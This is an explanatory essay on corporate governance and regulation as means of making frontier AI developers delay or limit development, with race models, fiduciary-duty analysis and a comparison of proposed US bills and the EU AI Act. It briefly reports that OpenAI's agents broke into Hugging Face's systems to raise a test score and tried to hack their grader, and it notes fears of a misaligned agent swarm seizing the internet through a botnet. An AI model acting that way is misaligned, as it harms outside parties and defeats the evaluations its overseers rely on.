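# Industry-wide rules or corporate-purpose reform as ways to make AI developers hold back

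## The companies, their legal duties and what restraint means

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten of them and that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, both said that development might have to slow down.

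Suppose the board of an AI developer has studied test results for its next model and believes the release should wait six months. Some people say the board can't wait because competitors would overtake the company, so they want safety rules that bind every developer. Others say the obstacle is company law, which directs the board to serve shareholders, who would lose money from the delay. They want to change a developer's legal purpose and who can sue it for departing from that purpose.

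### What counts as restraint

Restraint is a developer's choice to delay, limit, safeguard or forgo AI development or release for the sake of safety, to its own disadvantage. The plainest form is delaying training. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what people intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the delay would be extended if safety progress by January was too slow.

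A developer can also finish a model and withhold it, as OpenAI did in 2019 with the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. It held the model back for almost nine months over fears of misuse. Safeguards that burden the developer attract less notice. For example, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls "employee-like access". These evaluators take up staff time and see things that a company would normally keep secret.

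A developer can also refuse a customer. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift safeguards on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and rejected the Pentagon's terms. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, reported that a $200 million contract was at risk. According to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), the larger threat was that officials would label the company a "supply chain risk". That label usually goes to foreign adversaries, and it could also have driven away important business partners.

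The hardest part of the definition to apply is "at a cost to itself". In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some other models and might be spending the six weeks on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. In that case Anthropic had given up nothing, and the delay was not restraint. Another commenter thought that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. Amodei argues that the delay is a sacrifice because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of any lead. That seems right if Anthropic would otherwise have been pretraining in those weeks, but an outsider cannot check this without the company's training schedule. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher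 on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect a loss, but one day's price has too many causes to prove anything.

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is harder to classify. Its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that stops because something has just gone badly wrong is partly repairing a fault, and it may have had little choice. The board in the example can choose whether to wait, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

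Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, cares less about why a company pauses than about whether others can rely on the pause. Commenting on temporary changes of pace at Anthropic, he told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not only ad hoc decisions. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

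### What directors owe, and to whom

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who together form the board. The board appoints the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. In an ordinary company, shareholders cannot order the board to release a product or hold one back, so the board in the example has the power to wait.

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in another's interest, like the duty of a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance. Under the duty of care, directors must inform themselves properly before they decide. Under the duty of loyalty, they must not use their position to enrich themselves, or anyone else, at the company's expense.

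Shareholder primacy is one view of what the shareholders' interest is. It holds that directors must run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit, and some people think courts already enforce this as a rule. Even under a strict version, the board could wait six months, but it would need a financial reason, such as avoiding a scandal or the loss of customers after an accident, because the good of humanity would not be enough by itself.

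Courts seldom examine such reasons closely because, under the business judgment rule, they don't second-guess board decisions that are informed, disinterested and made in good faith. Suppose a shareholder sues over the six-month wait, claiming that it lost the company a billion dollars in sales. The judge first looks at how the directors decided, including whether they read the test results and heard from the engineers. The judge also checks whether any of them stood to gain from the delay, perhaps through a stake in a rival, and whether they honestly believed that waiting was good for the company. If the judge finds no problem, the judge dismisses the case without asking whether six months was too long. If most of the directors owned part of a rival, the court may stop deferring to them and require them to prove that the decision was fair.

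The same deference covers a board that reads the same test results and releases the model next week, so the rule allows directors to wait but doesn't encourage them to. Lawyers disagree about how much the rule protects a director who says openly that waiting will hurt the company and help everyone else.

Shareholders who lose in court, or never go there, can still vote the directors out. The business judgment rule is no defence against that.

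### Harm to people outside the company

None of these arrangements gives much weight to external harm, which falls on people outside the company and does not appear in its accounts. The harm Hugging Face suffered in July was a modest example. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss much worse harms, including large-scale cyberattacks and the malicious development of biological weapons. They also describe a 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required developers to plan against "critical harms", meaning outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

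In an invented example, waiting six months costs the company $2 billion in lost sales and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage to other people. The wait prevents $5 billion of damage on average, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole. But suppose the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any such damage, because victims would struggle to prove the cause or because the company would go bankrupt first. Waiting then saves the company only $500 million on average, which is less than the lost sales, so it looks like a mistake if only the company's accounts are considered.

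Lawsuits can make the company pay for some of that damage, but only when the person suing has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Someone injured by a model can sue the company for the injury but cannot sue its directors for breach of fiduciary duty, because directors do not owe that duty to strangers. Shareholders bring those claims, usually on the company's behalf. Before an accident happens, people outside the company can seldom get a court to make the board wait.

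Charities are a partial exception, since state attorneys general can hold them to their purpose. OpenAI therefore needed to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could restructure, as Frazier explains in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025). Frazier doubts that state attorneys general have the resources or political will for this work, and would prefer a federal charter for frontier developers, with Congress approving their corporate structure.

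### Who controls the leading developers

Most large companies are ordinary corporations. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholder returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Control of the board |
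| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC, not listed | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed | A trust elects a majority; the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on the other seats |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold the largest block of votes |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes |
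| Microsoft | Ordinary listed company | No controlling shareholder |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | Elon Musk holds more than 80% of votes |

The last row has changed a good deal within the year. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Musk expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes after its listing (SpaceX, 2026, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*). By August it had published its first quarterly results as a public company (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream*). The AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and by October Musk had announced another change, to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The owner may also change, since SpaceX was negotiating a merger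 with Tesla, Musk's car company, in late November.

At SpaceX, then, the six-month wait is up to Musk. Other shareholders might sue over it, but they cannot outvote him. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder to protect its directors, so shareholders could vote them out over an unpopular wait.

The two PBCs have each separated control from ownership. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, though it held only 26% of the shares when the arrangement took effect in October 2025. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, adds that the Foundation can halt a model's release but is not the only party that can dismiss directors. The arrangement is weakened by the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's, which are largely the same people. At the start, all but one of the Foundation's directors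 also sat on the company's board, so the people who would decide whether to delay a release for the sake of the mission were also responsible for the business. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced another director, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its November listing, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of its board. Anthropic's seven founders have the deciding vote on the remaining seats through a separate company of their own.

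### Two diagnoses

According to the market diagnosis, the board does not wait six months because its rivals would carry on and most leads in this industry are shorter than that. The remedy is an industry-wide mandate, which would place a legal safety requirement on all comparable developers so that none loses ground to a rival by complying.

According to the law diagnosis, the board goes ahead instead of waiting because its directors answer to shareholders for lost money but to nobody for harm to outsiders. The remedy is corporate-purpose reform, which would change what directors must aim at, to whom they owe duties, or who can enforce those duties.

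People in the industry mostly talk in terms of the market. Axios called the developers' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Such statements deserve some skepticism, because executives who blame the race are also excusing their own part in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it.

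Competition may also encourage restraint. Amodei tells recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is thin evidence because it is one chief executive's account of his own company's recruiting. If he is right, the advantage in recruiting can sometimes offset what a company gives up through restraint.

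The diagnosis that blames the law depends on the difference between ranking and balancing. Frazier describes a letter in which critics of OpenAI's restructuring objected that its key decision-makers would lose their "primary fiduciary duty" to the charitable mission. A director with that duty must rank the mission first, whereas a director of a public benefit corporation must balance it against shareholder returns, and could do so honestly and still release the model. It is much harder to show that this difference would change an actual decision than to show that it exists.

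A board may fear both its rivals and its shareholders, and freeing it from one fear would leave the other. It's also possible that neither diagnosis is right. The directors may have read the test results and wrongly concluded that the model is safe, or a founder with most of the votes may want to build it first, even without pressure from rivals or shareholders.

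## How the binding constraint decides which reform works

The binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would change what a company does. Which obstacle that is depends on the amounts at stake.

### One company's calculation

Return to the board that thinks its next model should wait six months. Waiting costs the company an amount c directly, in postponed sales and extra testing. If rivals carry on, the company also loses s, the business that customers take to them. The wait prevents h, the expected external harm. The company gives that harm a weight a, which is 0 under strict shareholder primacy and 1 under a full duty to the public. It will wait without any rule if

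a·h > c + s

Suppose, in billions of dollars, that c is 2 and h is 5, as in the earlier example of a $2 billion wait that prevents $5 billion of damage, and that s is 6. A company with a = 0 would give up 8 by waiting and get nothing in return. A full public duty would raise a to 1, but the board would still release the model, because 5 is less than 8.

An enforced common rule makes the rivals wait as well, so s disappears. Breaking the rule also carries an expected penalty p, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The company complies if

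a·h + p > c

The company with the public duty now waits even if the penalty is zero, because 5 is more than 2, so its rivals were the binding constraint.

If the expected harm is 10, the same company waits even without a rule, since 10 is more than 8, but only if its directors weigh harm to outsiders almost as heavily as the company's own money. If they gave it half the weight, they would count the harm as 5 and release the model. This is the practical worry about the balancing duty in a PBC.

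A company may also be willing to wait but unable to afford it. If waiting would cost it 8 and it can lose only 7 before it runs out of cash, it can't afford to wait, whatever its corporate purpose. A common rule would lower the cost to 2, which the company could afford.

A profit-only company complies with the rule only if p is more than 2. When p is lower, the two remedies can help each other. Suppose the fine is $30 billion but the regulator catches only 5% of breaches, so p is 1.5 and the profit-only company breaks the rule. A company with even a weak public duty, say a = 0.2, also counts the harm of 5 as 1. Together these come to 2.5, which is enough to make it comply.

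The result in this model depends heavily on the rule being enforced. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that when everyone else complies, a company that secretly speeds up still improves its chances of winning the market. If cheating would bring in another 6, deterring the profit-only company takes a penalty above 8, and deterring even the company with the full duty takes one above 3. Rivals abroad whom the rule doesn't reach would also preserve part of s.

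Directors can count s as a loss, even though rivals gain what the company loses, because no proposed duty asks them to care about their competitors' profits. A company that cared equally about everyone would not count s and would wait whenever h exceeded c. A mission-minded board may also count s because it thinks the world is worse off if less careful companies take the lead.

### What the race models assume and derive

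*To regulate or not* (2019) already separated c from s. In its model of a race to build powerful AI, developers who follow safety procedures incur a cost and also move more slowly than those who ignore them.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everybody. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing.

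Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, so the team gains ε × e × safety/μ from the cut. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the team loses ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when safety is μ/(e·n), so the teams choose that level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

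If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by taking more. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.15 means 85%.

Every team in the model loses everything in a disaster, including the team that caused it, and they still cut their safety, so fear of disaster is not enough to stop a race. Corporate-purpose reform could still help, because a company whose purpose is that somebody should build safe AI should have low enmity (a low e). OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018, when it said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and would help it instead. Low enmity can also have commercial causes. *Safe Transformative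 AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on pledges to share extreme profits, suggests that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster if arriving first brings little advantage or if the disaster would damage the wider economy. But a mission can also raise enmity, because a company convinced that only it can be trusted with the technology will mind a great deal if a rival wins.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were more hopeful. All three then worked at OpenAI. They assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they treated companies as caring only about profit, which they did not believe but regarded as a kind of worst case. Each of two companies either develops responsibly (cooperates) or doesn't (defects), and it cooperates if that has the higher expected payoff given how likely it thinks the other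 is to do the same. From this they derived five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more confidence that the other company will cooperate
- a larger gain when both cooperate
- a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate
- a smaller gain from exploiting the other's cooperation
- a worse outcome when both defect

Trust can partly substitute for a law in this framework. For the company with a full public duty, and with c, s and h at 2, 6 and 5, waiting is worth 5 − 2 = 3 if its rival also waits and 5 − 2 − 6 = −3 if the rival doesn't. If releasing the model is worth 0 either way, the company should wait when it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to wait. But if releasing while the rival waits would win it 6 of the rival's business, no amount of trust is enough, because waiting is worth at most 3. Regulation helps by removing the option to defect or by penalizing it. Askell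 and colleagues thought regulation was the most likely reason that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety.

They also warned that a one-round model makes the problem look harder than it is, because real companies interact repeatedly and can retaliate. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this repeated interaction. Two companies that care only about profit continuously choose how fast to develop, from a pause (0) to top speed (1), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can strike at any time. Progress raises a company's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

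The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how quickly racing would bring on the disaster. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium (neither company gains by departing from it alone) and all-out racing is not. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between the cutoffs, both outcomes are possible, and each company's best course depends on what it expects the other to do. Companies in that range can hold back without a penalty or a new duty if each has good reason to trust that the other will too. If they also counted some of society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain.

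The two models give opposite results on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, two evenly matched teams at full enmity have a 50% chance of disaster, which rises to about 67% when they can see each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, hidden progress is the danger, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't punish anyone. Frontier developers release AI systems several times a year and watch each other closely, so the later model seems a better guide here, though it has only two companies and assumes that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever they do.

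Gan's model comes closest to comparing the diagnosis that blames the market with the one that blames the law. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each has a commercial incentive to get there early, and each ignores the damage that a catastrophe it caused would do to the other two. When the labs race, the dangerous period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6%.

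Gan then removed the two causes one at a time. Without the reward for speed, the risk falls to 12%. If the reward stays but each lab counts the damage its research does to all three labs, the risk falls to 33%. In a milder version where racing carries a 25% risk, making the labs count the damage helps more. It closes 80% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 69% for removing the reward. Which cause matters more may therefore depend on how dangerous the technology is.

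These are scenarios, not estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model also includes only damage to the labs' own stakes. A duty to the public would cover far more damage, so the 33% probably understates what such a duty could achieve if every lab had it.

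If only one lab slows to the common-rule pace, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the rule achieves. Gan correctly concludes that one lab's restraint does much less than a common rule, but the lab is one of three, and 27% is not far below a third. The figure shows that h is smaller for a company that waits alone, though waiting alone still reduces the risk.

More competitors generally make matters worse in these models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), extra companies shift the industry's resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, and they would all gain from a rule that stopped them.

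### When leaders see no need for restraint

The h in the model is the harm that a company's leaders expect, which may be far below the true figure. Suppose the true harm is 5 but the directors believe it is 1. Even with a full public duty and every rival waiting, they weigh a harm of 1 against a gain of 2 and release the model. Changing the company's legal purpose would not alter that decision, because the directors already think the release serves the public. A common rule would stop them only if the penalty exceeded 1, though better evidence of the harm might persuade them without any penalty. Askell and colleagues noted that overconfident companies may spend too little on safety even when their incentives are good. The directors may also be right about the harm, in which case a mandate would make them hold back without good reason.

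Belief is difficult to separate from incentives, since people who profit from speed have a reason to conclude that speed is safe.

### Rival predictions

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what developers will do.

| Question | If rivals are the obstacle | If duties to shareholders are the obstacle | If leaders see no need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do PBCs restrain more than comparable ordinary firms? | Only with a comfortable lead | Yes, even with rivals close behind | No |
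| Does restraint shrink as rivals close in? | Yes | Little, because ordinary firms show little to begin with | No |
| Do firms accept common rules they would not adopt alone? | Yes | Only to avoid penalties | Only to avoid penalties |
| Does a board's decision to stop hold? | Until losses to rivals become too great | Until shareholders sue or replace the directors | The board never decides to stop |

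Comparing PBCs with ordinary companies can't easily show whether legal form makes developers hold back, because cautious founders choose mission-bound forms. Even if Anthropic holds back more than Meta, its founders might have done the same in an ordinary corporation. There are also only two PBCs to compare. A better test would be a company that changed its legal form but kept its leaders, or a PBC whose cautious founders left.

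It is more useful to ask whether restraint shrinks under pressure, since one can follow the same company over time. A purely profit-driven company would never have held back for the public's sake, however long its lead. If a company restrains itself while it is ahead and stops when rivals catch up, it probably gave outsiders' interests some weight all along, but competitive pressure came to outweigh them. The main alternative explanation is that restraint was good for business at first, perhaps because it attracted customers or staff, and later stopped being so.

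*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played a two-player race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had expected more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

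Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and also when they were behind. The first effect held up in every version of the analysis, but the second was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions. Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed. The setback also fell on the player who took the risk, so the experiment doesn't measure how people weigh harm to outsiders. It is better evidence that people copy a reckless rival than it is for any claim about boards.

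Anthropic's safety policy bears on whether companies would accept common rules that they would not adopt alone. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously promised to follow some of those recommendations on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company kept certain safeguards against chemical and biological weapons unconditionally. If competition were the obstacle, one would expect a company to keep the precautions it considered worth taking alone and make the rest depend on others, as Anthropic did. But a company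 that had simply lost interest in the expensive precautions could have written the same policy.

Calls for regulation also reveal little about a, because a company can ask for a law that it expects never to pass, or one that would hurt smaller rivals more. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety standards that include independent audits. The accord is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the model, p is zero and s is unchanged, so signing reveals almost nothing about a. Support for a particular bill would reveal more, if the bill had penalties and would cost the company money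 this year.

When a board decides to stop and is then pressed into reversing itself, the source of the pressure helps show whether the law or the market is the obstacle. Pressure from shareholders who sue or replace directors suggests the law, and losing customers to a rival suggests the market. Pressure from staff and lenders is harder to classify. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days, although as a nonprofit board it had no shareholders to vote it out. Employees may threaten to leave because a competitor has offered them jobs, or because the decision has made their own shares worth less, and changing the directors' duties would not remove either reason.

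## The case for rules that bind every developer

Supporters of an industry-wide mandate argue that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and that only rules binding every developer can remove it. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat co-writing a federal safety bill, instead stresses the conflict of interest in self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," she said in her office's 2026 press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*.

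### What the companies' leaders propose

For several years Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws, such as California's SB 53. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. He now thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate AI models like aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

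In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents acted as a swarm and also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Afterward, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His September essay therefore proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, much as some banks have government supervisors working among their staff. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step alone and asked governments to require it of other developers.

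In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a five-part law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing. He still rejected a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. Altman said these limits "can increase over time as confidence in safety measures increases", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei's plan mainly restricts speed, so a developer could eventually reach any level of capability if it went slowly and carefully enough. OpenAI's plan would require safeguards before each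 increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), so a developer would have to stop at each level until it had them, even if it had progressed slowly.

A limit of that kind needs an agreed measure of capability, and a narrow measure would make the limit easy to get around. If the measure covered only what a model learns in pretraining, for example, a company could stay under the limit and still make its agents more dangerous by later training them to use tools and carry out long tasks.

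These advocates have commercial interests in what they propose. A rule that slows everyone keeps the leading developers ahead, and *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, charged that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Commercial interest can also favour a rule that places little burden on the company. In October Politico obtained a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

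Anthropic said the draft contained the proposals it had promoted since June, but the draft left out automated research, which Amodei's June essay had listed among the risks that could justify blocking a model. The draft's test of imminence is also demanding. The July break-in did little economic damage, so a regulator who wanted to act on it would have had to show that something far worse was about to happen. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Amodei's November principles go much further than the October draft, so it is unclear which of the two Anthropic would lobby for if Congress were close to a vote.

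### How a mandate works

Two bills in Congress show what a mandate could contain. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Jacobs, the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte is not a sponsor of the new version. A third bill, the MONITOR Act, would go further by requiring a license for each model. The European Union's AI Act is already law.

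Each of these rules has to define whom it covers. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The original FRONTIER Act instead set duties that grew with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A threshold based on computing power becomes less reliable as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. One based on company size can miss a small company with a dangerous model. That gap matters less today for a mandate meant to end a race, because nearly all the companies close enough to overtake one another are large.

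The law must also specify when models are to be tested. Most proposals concentrate on public release, but a developer's own staff use a new model before anyone else does, often to build the next one. The SAFE draft would require tests before either internal or external deployment, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Even that might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the break-in in August by pressing for rules on containing models.

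Who should do the testing is more contentious. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies, whereas FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organizations. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted the same contract next year would still have a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that with only about five frontier labs to examine, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry.

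Testing does little unless someone can act on a bad result. The institute was commenting on a framework that required the government to evaluate each model but did not let it block any, and that let a developer release its model if the evaluators missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would then let everything through. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary the power to block a release, and FRONTIER would also let the government stop dangerous models. In September, senators negotiating a separate bill discussed letting companies go to federal court to challenge an order blocking a model, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The effect of an order would then depend largely on whether the model stayed off the market during the case.

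Whether a company that cares only about profit complies depends on the penalty. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum is $1.5 billion. In the running example, waiting costs $2 billion even when every rival waits too, so the company would do better to release the model and pay the fine. An order to withdraw the model is a stronger threat because it takes away the sales that made breaking the rule worthwhile. SAFE would combine civil penalties with emergency orders.

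Rules are easiest to enforce at release, since no company can launch a product in secret, and much harder to enforce during training. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the step that makes any promise about the pace of development verifiable. Without inspectors, a limit on that pace would mostly restrain honest developers.

The SAFE draft is the first bill in Congress to include something like a speed limit on AI development. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to build a model. Computing power would be an obvious input to limit. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

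The limit on growth is the part of SAFE that deals most directly with the race, because it makes hurrying less useful. Under a testing requirement, the first company to pass still launches first, so every company has a reason to hurry both to reach the test and to get through it.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations | The developer; the European Commission can run its own evaluation |
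| Binding safety standards | Yes, set by the government | None at federal level | General duties, with detail in a voluntary code |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary, before release | The federal government | The European Commission, with no approval needed before release |
| Limits on growth of capabilities | CAISI may impose them | None | None |
| Stricter state laws | Still allowed | Still allowed | One regulation for all member states |

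The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation from the developer. This would make developers consider more of the harm they cause others, though not damages they would avoid paying by going bankrupt. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and says that obeying the regulation should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, calling liability vital but not enough on its own.

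The bills have changed most on preemption, or whether federal law would override state laws. The June draft that FRONTIER grew out of would have blocked state rules for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version still aimed at uniform national standards. By December, neither FRONTIER nor SAFE would override stronger state laws. This allows a state to pass stricter rules if the federal ones turn out to be too weak, though developers then have to follow several sets of rules.

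### The European duties already in force

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Every covered developer must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on its model the information they need, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

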